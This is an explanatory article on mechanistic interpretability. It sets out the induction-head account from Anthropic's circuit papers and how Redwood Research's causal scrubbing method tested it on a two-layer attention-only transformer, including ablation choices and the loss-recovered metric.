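# Causal scrubbing tests of the induction head hypothesis in small attention-only transformers

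## The textbook account of induction heads

An induction head is a component of a transformer that helps the model continue a sequence it has already seen. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) identified and named these heads in very small models and explained them by two components working in sequence. This became the textbook account. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tested it with a method called causal scrubbing and found that the explanation accounted for only 35% of the benefit the heads provide.

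That number is easier to understand if you know how the textbook account works and why a transformer can be split into parts small enough to test that account.

### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 50,000. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer ones break into several. The surname "Dursley", with the space before it, becomes three tokens: " D", "urs" and "ley".

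At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The score for a prediction is its log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log loss is about 0.11 when $p = 0.9$, 0.69 when $p = 0.5$, and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. It doesn't depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the other tokens. The model's loss is the average over many predictions, and lower is better.

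Suppose a model has to continue a text that ends in "Mrs. Durs". Many continuations of "urs" are plausible from general statistics about English, so the model can't be confident in "ley". If "Mr. Dursley" appeared a few lines earlier, the model can predict "ley" with high confidence, provided it can find the earlier "urs" and reuse what followed it.

### Attention and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

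Ordinary language models alternate attention layers with feed-forward (MLP) layers, but the models discussed here have only attention layers. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes them as toy models that predict text poorly and that nobody deploys, but that isolate the part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another.

Attention heads do the moving. Each layer has several, and each head uses three learned matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream $x$. The query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ expresses what position $i$ looks for. The key $k_j = W_K x_j$ expresses what an earlier position $j$ offers for matching. The value $W_V x_j$ holds what the head will copy if it attends there. How strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ depends on the attention score, the product of query and key:

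$$\text{score}(i,j) = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

Softmax converts the scores for all positions up to and including $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it to the residual stream at position $i$. Because the weights sum to one, a head must attend somewhere even when it has nothing to match. In that case, induction heads typically attend to the first token, a special start marker, and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

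Most code for transformers glues the outputs of all heads in a layer together and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is mathematically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results. It sounds like bookkeeping, but the whole analysis rests on it. Write $e_j$ for the token embedding at position $j$, and $o_h(j)$ for what first-layer head $h$ added there. A second-layer head then reads

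$$x_j = e_j + \sum_h o_h(j), \qquad\text{so its key is}\qquad k_j = W_K e_j + \sum_h W_K\, o_h(j)$$

The key is a sum of contributions, one from the embedding and one from each first-layer head. Queries and values split up in the same way. Each contribution comes through its own path in the network, and an experimenter can alter one path without changing the others.

The paths affect each other slightly because layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer, and the scale depends on the whole sum. Elhage and colleagues treated the rescaling as a variable weight on the paths and left it out of their equations.

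### "Dursley", step by step

Redwood's post on the experiment, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, illustrates the textbook account with a passage about the Dursleys. The passage mentions Mr. Dursley, describes his drill company and moustache for a couple of sentences, and breaks off at "Mrs. Durs", where the right continuation is "ley". According to the textbook account, three things should happen in the model.

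1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the first "ley" attends one position back, to the first "urs". It copies information about that token forward, and so adds to the residual stream at "ley" a vector that means roughly "urs came before".
2. In the second layer, the induction head is at work on the second "urs". Its query comes from the embedding of "urs". The key at the first "ley" contains "urs came before". Query and key match, the score is high, and the head attends from the second "urs" back to the first "ley".
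3. The value at the first "ley" comes from the embedding of "ley". The head copies it over to the second "urs", where the unembedding turns it into a higher logit for "ley".

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes the same steps in terms of positions. The previous-token head writes "[A] is previous" at position $j$, which causes the induction head at position $i$, where the token is also A, to attend to $j$.

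Step 2 is peculiar because the induction head attends to "ley" on the basis of the token immediately to its left, not "ley" itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly that the content of the attended token is almost irrelevant to where the head attends, although it is essential to what the head outputs.

This is also why a single layer is not enough. A first-layer head computes its score from only the tokens at $i$ and $j$ and their positions. Here those tokens are "urs" and "ley", so the score can't depend on which token came before "ley". An earlier head has to copy that information to the position of "ley" first.

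The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, because it stores no table of which token tends to follow which. It can give the wrong prediction when a repeated token is followed by something new. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues found that the model's prediction at that spot got worse during training once induction heads had formed, because the model now predicted the " D" of "Dursley".

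### The term that does the matching

The additive residual stream allows a more exact statement of step 2. Put the sums for $x_i$ and $x_j$ into the attention score of a second-layer head, with $M$ as shorthand for $W_Q^\top W_K$, and multiply out:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = e_i^\top M e_j + \sum_h e_i^\top M\, o_h(j) + \sum_h o_h(i)^\top M e_j + \sum_{g,h} o_g(i)^\top M\, o_h(j)$$

The term $e_i^\top M e_j$ compares the two raw tokens, which is the only comparison a first-layer head could make. The K-composition terms, $e_i^\top M\, o_h(j)$, have a raw token on the query side and an earlier head's output on the key side. The Q-composition terms have an earlier head's output on the query side and a raw token on the key side. The terms in the double sum have earlier heads' outputs on both sides.

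Redwood's model has eight heads in each layer, so the formula contains 1 + 8 + 8 + 64 = 81 terms, leaving aside positional information. The textbook account keeps one of them, the K-composition term for the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the position just before, then $o_{\text{prev}}(j) = P e_{j-1}$, where $P$ is the product of its output and value matrices, and the surviving term is

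$$e_i^\top M P\, e_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before the candidate. Induction works if the matrix $MP$ gives a high number when the two tokens are the same (for example, when both are "urs") and a low number otherwise. Elhage and colleagues write the term as $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. Here $\text{Id}$ means that the query information stays where it is, $A^{h_{-1}}$ means that the key information moves forward by one token, and $W$ is the matrix that matches the tokens.

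### What the Anthropic papers showed

Elhage and colleagues based the account on a two-layer attention-only model. They first used the weights to measure how strongly each second-layer head could read what each first-layer head writes. Only K-composition stood out, between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. The team later found an error in their calculation of these connection strengths.

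The next test used a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Random tokens have no grammar and no usual neighbours, so a head can't rely on common word pairs. The suspected induction heads still attended to the right places. This is good evidence for what the heads do, but it doesn't show how they do it.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from the eigenvalues of matrices computed from the model's weights. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the matrix maps tokens to tokens and an eigenvalue is positive, then some combination of tokens raises the score of that same combination. A matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues is therefore a plausible "same token in, same token out" matrix. The account needs one such matrix to match tokens through the K-composition term and another to copy the attended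 token to the output. For every induction head in the model, both matrices scored extremely high for positive eigenvalues.

This evidence does not seem circular, even though the team had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, because, as they pointed out, a large K-composition term could still have had negative eigenvalues. They also admitted that the statistic is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens for themselves. The bigger limitation for this report is that the eigenvalues show that the matching term exists and has the right sign, but not how much of the attention score comes from that term and how much from the other terms in the sum.

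Elhage and colleagues tested the claim about values separately. They froze the attention patterns and ran the model several times to measure how much its predictions depend on one head's output passing through the values of a later head. The effect was small, which supports the idea that the induction head copies the plain token. They stressed that this test does not measure effects through queries and keys.

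Olsson and colleagues approached the question through behaviour, measuring in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Models with at least two layers acquire most of this ability in a short window early in training, when the gap in loss jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads appear in the same window. One-layer models show neither the jump nor induction heads.

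Two of their experiments went beyond correlation. In one, they changed the architecture so that each key could blend in the key of the previous token:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own amount of blending, $\sigma(\alpha)$, a number between 0 and 1. The blending gives the model the information that the previous-token head is supposed to supply. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In the other experiment, they deleted heads one at a time from trained models. In small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning depended on the induction heads.

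The deletions are the paper's strongest evidence that induction heads matter, but deleting a whole head doesn't show which components supply its input. The smeared keys come closer to the mechanism, since they show that access to the previous token is enough for the ability to develop. However, that result comes from a model with a different architecture, and other models may also rely on other information. Olsson and colleagues note that the 2021 paper had analyzed the circuit weight by weight for a single induction head.

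### The minimal version and the word "only"

Redwood turned the account into claims about the three inputs of an induction head:

- its values come only from the token embeddings;
- its queries come only from the token embeddings;
- its keys come only from the previous-token head.

This textbook hypothesis is stricter than the Anthropic team's own account. Elhage and colleagues called K-composition with a previous-token head the "minimal way to create an induction head". They added that other two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back, presumably so that induction heads can match on more than one token. In the Dursley text, an induction head would then check for " D" followed by "urs", not just "urs". Even the previous-token head in their main example attended somewhat to the current token and the token two back. Olsson and colleagues also illustrated more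 sophisticated versions, in which earlier heads shift information on the query side as well.

However, according to the same paper, all the induction heads in the small models have the K-composition term "driving their attention pattern", and a reader could reasonably take that as the full explanation. This simple version is the one that spread. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) still uses it to introduce induction heads, with the example of the word "waxwing" split into "w", "ax" and "wing". At a second "w", the head attends to "ax" and promotes it.

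### A mechanism and a behaviour with the same name

Alexandre Variengien argued in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that Anthropic had defined "induction head" twice, in 2021 as a mechanism (the two-head circuit in a two-layer attention-only model) and in 2022 as a behaviour. In the 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues conceded that their earlier usage had been vague and settled on two properties measured on repeated random tokens: prefix matching, where the head attends to tokens that earlier followed the current one, and copying, where its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. This definition does not require a previous-token head or any particular way of computing the keys.

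In practice, a head can meet one definition without meeting the other. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that some induction heads in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, use a different mechanism. An earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one. This mechanism, called Q-composition, requires positional information in the residual stream. Redwood's model can't use it because the model adds positional information only to the inputs of queries and keys.

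Good scores on random tokens are also little evidence of what a head does with real text. One head in a 13-billion-parameter Anthropic model scores 0.85 on prefix matching, and in text translated into several languages, it attends to the earlier translation of the word that comes next. Variengien suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural text and fall back on plain induction when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use.

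Redwood's test concerns the mechanism. A head can match prefixes and copy tokens while building its keys and queries from sources that the textbook hypothesis leaves out. Variengien, who had seen Redwood's results, thought the two-head circuit was probably the best short description of these heads, but could not tell whether it was "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on".

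## How causal scrubbing turns an explanation into an experiment

To choose between Variengien's two possibilities, you need a measure of how much behaviour an explanation accounts for, but interpretability researchers had no standard one in 2022. Olsson and colleagues, for instance, gave six lines of evidence about induction heads, and readers had to judge how close these came to a full account.

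Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022) proposed a procedure to replace that judgement. A researcher first states the explanation precisely enough to determine which activations (the values that the model's components compute) should be interchangeable between inputs. The researcher then makes all of those swaps at once and measures how much worse the model performs. If the explanation is correct and leaves out nothing that matters, performance should barely change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists causal scrubbing as one of two popular ways to check that a circuit causes the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

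### An explanation in three parts

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a behaviour, which Redwood defines as the average of a function $f$ over a dataset $D$. The function takes an input $x$ and returns a number. For a language model, $x$ contains a text and the token that came next, and $f$ runs the model on the text and returns its log loss on that token. The dataset determines which behaviour is studied. If every text contains A followed by B and ends with a second A, the behaviour is induction.

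A hypothesis about how the model does this has three parts, $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is the model's computational graph. Each node is a computation, and the arrows show which results feed into which later computations. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model, provided that $G$ gives the same result as $f$ on every input.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a simpler graph. Its nodes usually compute something a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
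- $c$ is a map from $I$ into $G$. It gives each node of $I$ its own node in $G$, and wherever $I$ has an arrow, $G$ must have one between the corresponding nodes. The input of $I$ goes to the input of $G$, and the output to the output.

Any part of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant for the behaviour, according to the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing checks whether inputs that have the same value at a node of $I$ are interchangeable at the corresponding node of $G$. It can't check whether the node of $G$ encodes a feature such as "greater than 3" in a particular way, because the map only pairs up nodes and doesn't specify how to read the feature off a vector of activations. Redwood considered the test strong enough to be meaningful, though too weak to eliminate every false hypothesis.

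A hypothesis can also be about paths alone. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give an example with induction heads in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work. In their example, $I$ is a copy of $G$ without the arrow from the first attention layer to the values of the induction heads. Omitting that arrow amounts to claiming that the heads copy nothing important from the first layer, without specifying what the remaining paths carry. The textbook hypothesis consists mostly of claims like this one.

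### Which activations can change

Redwood explains the replacements with a small artificial model. Its input is three numbers and a label, $x = (z_1, z_2, z_3, y)$. Nodes A, B and C compute values from the numbers, node D combines those values, and the output node compares D's result with the label to get the log loss. The hypothesis is that A checks whether $z_1 > 3$, B checks whether $z_2 > 3$, and D checks whether at least one of these is true. Under the hypothesis, the third number and node C are unimportant.

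The inputs (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both start with a number greater than 3, so A should mean the same thing on both. While the model runs on (5, 6, 7, True), you can therefore replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4, True), and the loss should stay about the same. You can't do this with B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. You can do it with D, because at least one of the first two numbers in each input is greater than 3.

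The hypothesis also permits much freer replacements of anything that is unimportant under it. If A depends only on $z_1$, then the values of $z_2$ and $z_3$ that go into A can come from any other input in the dataset. The same holds for the values of $z_1$ and $z_3$ that go into B. C can run on an input unrelated to the original.

The first number has to stay above 3 as an input to A and should be random as an input to B, but in the ordinary graph both nodes receive the same number. Redwood therefore unfolds the graph into a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. When all the copies are the same, the tree computes exactly what the original model computes. But an experimenter can also give different paths different inputs. Replacing an activation then means replacing all the copies of the input that lead to it.

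Induction heads present the same obstacle, because their keys and values are computed from the same residual stream. Testing the claim that the previous-token head matters for the keys but not for the values requires giving the keys and values different versions of that head's output.

### The algorithm

Redwood compares a hypothesis to a blacklist that rules out certain exchanges of activations. Causal scrubbing makes all the other exchanges in a single run, starting at the output and working backwards.

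1. Draw a random input from the dataset. This is the reference input for the output node.
2. Look at the nodes that feed directly into the current node. For each one that has a counterpart in $I$, draw a new input at random from those that agree with the current reference input on the value of that counterpart. The new input becomes the reference for that branch of the tree.
3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed into the current node, draw a single random input from the whole dataset, run the model on it, and take their activations from that run.
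4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 along each important branch until it reaches the input.
5. Compute the nodes forward again from these mixed activations, up to the output, and record the result.
6. Do all of this many times and average the results.

Redwood calls this average the scrubbed expectation, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$, and compares it with the model's ordinary average, $E_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$.

One run of the small example could start with the reference input (5, 6, 7, True), and the label stays True throughout. For D, the algorithm randomly draws an input with at least one number above 3 in the first two places, say (8, 0, 4). The first number in (8, 0, 4) is above 3, so for A it draws another input where that is true, say (9, 1, 2). The second number in (8, 0, 4) is not above 3, so for B it draws another input where that is true, say (2, 3, 8). C gets any random input, say (1, 7, 5). Only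 the 9 has to stay inside A, and only the 3 inside B. The other numbers in each come from further random draws.

D's computation no longer uses any of the original three numbers. B's result has changed from yes to no. This is allowed because the hypothesis only requires that "at least one" remains true. If the hypothesis is right, D should still produce an activation that represents True, and the loss should stay low.

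Suppose A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 5. The interpretation would still allow a 4 to replace the 9, and A would then return False. B already returns False in this run, so D would produce an activation that means False while the label is True. The loss would go up, and the mistake would show up in the average over many runs.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* states that each node of the interpretation receives the same combinations of values, with the same frequencies, as it would in normal runs. This is because the first input comes straight from the dataset, and each later draw replaces an input with a random one from those with the same value at the node in question, which doesn't change how often each input turns up overall. If large first numbers tend to come with large second numbers in the dataset, then the answers to "is $z_1 > 3$?" and "is $z_2 > 3$?"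 remain correlated in the scrubbed runs.

The appendix also proves that scrubbing preserves nothing else. Of all the ways to fill the tree with inputs while keeping those combinations intact, scrubbing has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random. In the example, once you know whether each number is above 3, you can't learn anything more about the second number from the exact value of the first.

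In step 3, all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input. If each had its own, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn the same attention layer as one node or as eight separate heads. Separate inputs would also break correlations between the unimportant nodes, and so test a stronger claim. Redwood wanted to keep the inputs to a node somewhat realistic, but considered both options reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses.

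Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) independently restated the algorithm in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and in their version each unimportant connection gets its own random input. They also pointed out that most tests of a circuit alter only the connections outside it, whereas causal scrubbing alters every connection in the network, including those the hypothesis treats as important. The algorithm uses the interpretation $I$ only to determine which inputs can replace which, and never changes a value inside $I$ to see whether the model responds in the same way.

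Treating every path separately increases computing time. If each layer of an interpretation has two nodes, and each of them reads both nodes in the layer before, the number of paths doubles with every layer and passes a thousand after ten. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, as Redwood Research acknowledged in the discussion of its post. The method is still manageable for small models. Redwood also tried it on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, where a single run for the most detailed hypothesis combined as many as 51 different inputs.

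### Why not zero or the average

For causal scrubbing, Redwood chose resampling ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different, randomly drawn input. Researchers had already been replacing activations for years, but mostly with other values. Zero ablation, which Olsson and colleagues used to delete attention heads, sets a component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and causal tracing adds random noise.

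When Redwood says that a component "doesn't matter", it means that the model uses no information in the component's output about the particular input, though it may still depend on the output looking roughly the way it usually does. Resampling fits this claim because it replaces the output with an ordinary one that the same component produced on a different input. A stronger claim would be that nothing in the model reads the output at all. If that were true, you could replace the output with enormous numbers and see no effect, but in a real model this would disrupt almost everything.

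Redwood gave three reasons against zero and mean ablation.

The most familiar problem with zero and mean ablation is that they can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Imagine that a component's output has two dimensions and that its usual values form a ring. The average lies in the empty middle of the ring, and zero may lie somewhere else. Training did not determine what later layers do with such values. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, calls zero ablation noisy for this reason. Redwood allowed that zero ablation is a little more defensible for models trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, although it is rarely clear how such a model copes with the missing parts.

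It is also hard to predict how the artificial value will affect the score. Suppose a model predicts a number, and one of its modules is irrelevant on the data you are studying, but the model gives larger answers when the module's output is set to its average. If the model's answers on these data are generally too high, mean ablation makes them worse and the module wrongly looks useful, while if they are generally too low, mean ablation improves them and the module wrongly looks harmful.

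The remaining reason is that a constant removes variation that the model may rely on. Redwood's example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally computes its answer from M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it falls back on M3 and does almost as well. Suppose a researcher tests whether M2 matters, and M2's average output is zero. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set M2's output to zero, as dropout does, so M3 takes over, performance hardly changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that M2 was doing nothing. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input. Because M2 doesn't appear to be switched off, the model still uses it and gets the answer wrong, which shows that it normally depends on M2.

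Redwood called this example somewhat unrealistic, but the logic holds for any model with a backup. The example also shows that resampling is harsh, because a resampled M2 supplies wrong information, which can do more damage than no information. The resulting drop in performance is good evidence that the model uses M2, but a poor estimate of how well the model would perform without M2. Measuring use is appropriate because causal scrubbing tests a claim about how the model works.

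*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. It also warns that the results of such experiments depend on the replacement value, the scoring method, and the set of inputs that supplies the replacements, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

### Splitting an activation into an estimate and an error

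The algorithm lets one input replace another only if both give exactly the same value in the interpretation. This works well for yes-or-no questions, where half the dataset may qualify, but badly for detailed features. Redwood's example is a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. The web probably contains only one such text, so the algorithm has nothing to exchange it with and can't test the hypothesis. Continuous quantities cause similar trouble, because nearly equal values don't count as the same.

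To test claims about such quantities, Redwood rewrites the graph $G$, which can take any form that computes the same function as the model. If a node plays different roles on different paths, for example, a researcher can duplicate it and interpret each copy separately. If only some directions of a vector are supposed to matter, the researcher can split the vector into those directions and the rest.

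The rewrite that matters most for the induction experiment works as follows. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of some component on input $x$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the researcher's estimate of that activation, which follows from a theory about what the component does. Then it is always true that

$$a(x) = \varphi(x) + \big[a(x) - \varphi(x)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the error of the estimate. The two terms become separate nodes in $G$, and the hypothesis is that only the estimate matters. Causal scrubbing then keeps the estimate for the current input and takes the error from a random other input $x'$:

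$$a_{\text{scrubbed}}(x) = \varphi(x) + \big[a(x') - \varphi(x')\big]$$

If the estimate is perfect, the error is always zero and scrubbing changes nothing. If $\varphi$ is zero for every input, the estimate is useless and the formula reduces to $a(x')$, which is ordinary resampling of the whole component. Most estimates fall in between, and the loss then reflects how much useful information is missing from the theory. An estimate can be quite inaccurate and still pass if the model doesn't use the information in the error.

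Redwood preferred to resample the error, although it would be simpler to drop it and run the model on $\varphi(x)$ alone. Resampling keeps the variation in the scrubbed activation roughly the same as what later layers normally receive. Redwood rejected zero ablation for the same reason.

In the parenthesis model, Redwood used this to test the claim that one first-layer head computes the proportion of parentheses that are open. The estimate was a function that turns this proportion into a vector, and everything else in the head's output went into the error term. In a later hypothesis about the induction model, the estimate is what certain first-layer heads would write if they attended only to the current position.

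The freedom to rewrite lets a researcher replace the whole model with a giant lookup table that lists the right output for every input. The table would meet the requirement that $G$ computes the same function, but a hypothesis about it would explain nothing about the network. Redwood answers that causal scrubbing is meant only to check explanations, not to guarantee that they are about mechanisms. In their draft, Chan and colleagues more bluntly called the permission to rewrite "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". The simplest estimates, such as a head's output under a fixed attention pattern, don't raise this worry because their meaning is clear. But the freedom to rewrite contributes to the wider problem that some false hypotheses pass the test.

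### Loss recovered

The scrubbed loss on its own is hard to interpret. A loss of 1.9 might be excellent on one dataset and terrible on another. Redwood therefore puts it on a scale between two reference points:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ is the intact model's average loss, and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its average loss under causal scrubbing. If the baseline loss is 4.0 and the original loss is 1.0, a scrubbed loss of 1.9 gives (4.0 − 1.9) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 70%.

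The percentage can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. In the same example, a scrubbed loss of 4.3 would give −10%, because the scrubbed model would be doing worse than the baseline. A scrubbed loss of 0.7 would give 110%, which can happen when the replacements remove something that was hurting the model's predictions on this dataset. Redwood described the percentage as an aid to arithmetic that is "not very meaningful as a fraction", but a value closer to 100% does mean that the scrubbed loss is closer to the original.

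The formula compares averages, so it doesn't require the scrubbed model to give the same output as the original on each input. Redwood rejected the stricter comparison because part of what a model does is noise. A network with random weights, for example, does nothing interesting, yet to match all its outputs you would have to account for every weight.

The general method uses shuffled labels for its baseline. The model makes its normal predictions, but the experimenter scores each one against the correct answer to another, randomly chosen input. This corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's outputs have no relation to its inputs. The baseline is easy to beat because confident predictions incur a high loss when scored against labels from other inputs. The baseline loss is therefore higher than the loss from ignoring the input and guessing based on overall frequencies.

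The parenthesis model shows how much this matters. Redwood began with a claim about which three attention heads send important information to the output and what each one checks. It then added two claims, one about how two of the heads get their information and one about how the third does. The hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss with one addition, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. This decline is expected, since each new claim makes the hypothesis more specific and so permits more replacements. An interpretation that copies the entire model permits almost no replacements and scores 100% without explaining anything.

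The scrubbed model recovered 72% of the gap between the shuffled baseline and the original model, but its loss was still 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the original. About 26% of the strings in the dataset were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a probability of 26% would have had a loss of only 0.57. The scrubbed model did worse than this because it still made confident predictions, and enough of them were wrong. For the induction heads, Redwood chose a different baseline that isolates what the heads themselves contribute.

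## The test of the textbook hypothesis

Redwood ran the test on an attention-only model with two layers, each with eight heads and preceded by layer normalisation. The model was trained on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The test used 300-token texts from a held-out part of the same dataset.

Redwood's model feeds position vectors directly to each head's queries and keys, an unusual method that Press, Smith and Lewis introduced in *Shortformer* (2020) so that a model could store and reuse what it had computed for earlier text. GPT-2 instead adds a vector for each position to the token embeddings at the start, so positional information travels through the residual stream with everything else. Redwood's choice helps the test, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out. When an experimenter replaces an activation with one from the same position in another text, the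 tokens it was computed from change, but the position vectors stay the same.

### Finding the heads

Redwood labels heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head in the second layer. To find the induction heads, the researchers ran the model on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and looked at where each second-layer head attended. They plotted each head's attention as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. An induction head attends from a later " D" to an earlier "urs", and from a later "urs" to an earlier "ley". This produces short diagonal stripes on the grid wherever the name repeats. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 had these stripes. On tokens with no earlier occurrence, they mostly attended to the start marker.

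A previous-token head is easier to spot because its attention grid has one long line just below the main diagonal. Head 0.0 fit this pattern, though not perfectly. In a sample from OpenWebText, it sometimes attended to the current token (at " to", for example), and at " Barcelona" it put much of its attention on the start marker.

*Some common confusion about induction heads* distinguishes a head's behaviour from its mechanism. Redwood picked heads 1.5 and 1.6 by eye, based on their behaviour, and could then test the mechanism because the selection did not depend on how the heads compute their keys and queries. The researchers thought that both heads probably do other things besides induction, but called them induction heads for convenience.

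### Which predictions count

Many predictions in ordinary text have little to do with induction. After "the", for instance, whatever followed the previous "the" is a poor guide to what comes next. Redwood therefore measured the loss only on predictions right after certain tokens, which it chose using two simple rules.

A bigram rule predicts the next token from the current one alone, based on how often each pair occurs in the corpus. An induction rule starts from the same statistics and adjusts them to the text so far. For a pair AB, Redwood found all earlier occurrences of A in the same text and counted how many had B after them ($m$) and how many had something else ($n$). The induction rule then gives B the probability

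$$P_\beta(B \mid A) = \sigma\!\left(\ln \frac{P(B \mid A)}{1 - P(B \mid A)} + \beta\,(m - n)\right)$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the bigram probability, $\beta$ sets the weight given to repetition, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose "ley" follows "urs" 10% of the time in the corpus, and $\beta$ is 2. If "urs" has occurred once before in the text, with "ley" after it, the rule raises the probability of "ley" from 10% to 45%. When "ley" comes next, the log loss is 0.8 instead of 2.3. If something else followed the earlier "urs", the rule lowers the probability of "ley" to 1.5%, and the loss when "ley" comes next is 4.2.

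Redwood averaged the losses of the induction rule and the bigram rule over every occurrence of a token A in the corpus. If the induction rule's average loss was lower by at least a small margin, Redwood added A to the list. A fragment like "urs" is a plausible candidate, since its continuation depends on whose name is in the text.

The dataset is filtered only by the list, so it still contains texts in which A occurs for the first time and texts in which A was previously followed by something different. Redwood Research kept these because it wanted to understand what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how the model carries it out. To pass the test, a hypothesis must therefore also account for cases with nothing to match, because a scrubbed head that attends to an unrelated token and copies it will usually make the prediction worse.

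Redwood guessed that other ways of choosing the list would give similar results. But the restriction makes the test easier. The same hypotheses recovered a smaller share of the loss when the researchers measured it on all tokens.

### The 0.053 to be explained

The original model had an average loss of 0.160 on the selected predictions. For the baseline, Redwood paired each text with another text and replaced the outputs of heads 1.5 and 1.6 with their outputs on the other text. The rest of the model ran on the original text. The loss rose to 0.213.

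The textbook hypothesis has to explain the difference of 0.053 between a loss of 0.213, which is 0% on the loss-recovered scale, and a loss of 0.160, which is 100%.

This baseline is much stricter than the shuffled labels Redwood Research uses for the general method. Without working induction heads, the model can still use bigram statistics and its fourteen other heads. With shuffled labels as the baseline, the performance from these sources would count in favour of any hypothesis about the induction heads, including a useless one. The comparison is also fairly clean because heads 1.5 and 1.6 are in the last layer, so no later head could compensate for the change.

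The 0.053 includes everything the two heads contribute on these tokens, whether or not it is induction. It has little to do with the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, which requires a 500th token and so can't be calculated on Redwood's shorter texts. A recovery of 35% therefore means 35% of the benefit from two particular heads on a selected set of predictions. It does not measure how much of in-context learning the textbook account explains.

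The losses are oddly low. An average log loss of 0.160 corresponds to a typical probability of about 85% for the right token, which is hard to believe for a toy model on web text, and Redwood did not explain it. The later path patching paper suggests that the 2022 losses are on a different scale. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same list of tokens and found that resampling the induction behaviour (apparently head 1.5 alone) changed the loss on a prediction by 0.907 on average, counting increases and decreases alike. Since log loss is never negative, the average change can't exceed the sum of the average losses before and after resampling. In 2022 that sum was only 0.373, even with both heads replaced.

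Redwood may have added up the losses on the selected predictions but divided by the total number of tokens. If so, the main result would not change, because a factor that applies to every loss cancels out in the percentages.

### Two texts and three pathways

Because the textbook hypothesis mostly specifies which paths matter, each node of its interpretation stands for whatever the model computes there. Two different texts will almost never produce the same value at such a node, so causal scrubbing leaves the important paths unchanged. The test amounts to resampling ablation along all the other paths.

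Redwood also simplified the sampling by giving each text a single partner, which supplied all its replacements in every experiment. This makes the results easier to compare, since differences between experiments can't come from using different partners.

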